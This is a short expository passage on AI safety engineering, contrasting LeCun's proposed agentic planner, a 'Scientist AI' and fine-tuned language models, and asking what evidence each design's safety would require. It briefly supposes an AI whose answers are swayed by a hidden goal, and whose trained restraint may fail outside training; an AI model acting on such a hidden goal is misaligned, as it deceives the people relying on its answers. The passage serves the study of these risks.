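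Detailed safety work depends on a system's design, so nobody could have done it for a turbojet in 1930. The machine LeCun proposes would be an agentic planner, and its engineers would have to show that its guardrails cover every harmful plan it might find. Engineers of a Scientist AI would need evidence that its probabilities are accurate and that no hidden goal affects its answers. LeCun complains, in a talk transcribed by Language Log, that developers add safety to language models by fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. Those developers have to find out whether the restraint a model learns this way holds in situations the training did not cover.
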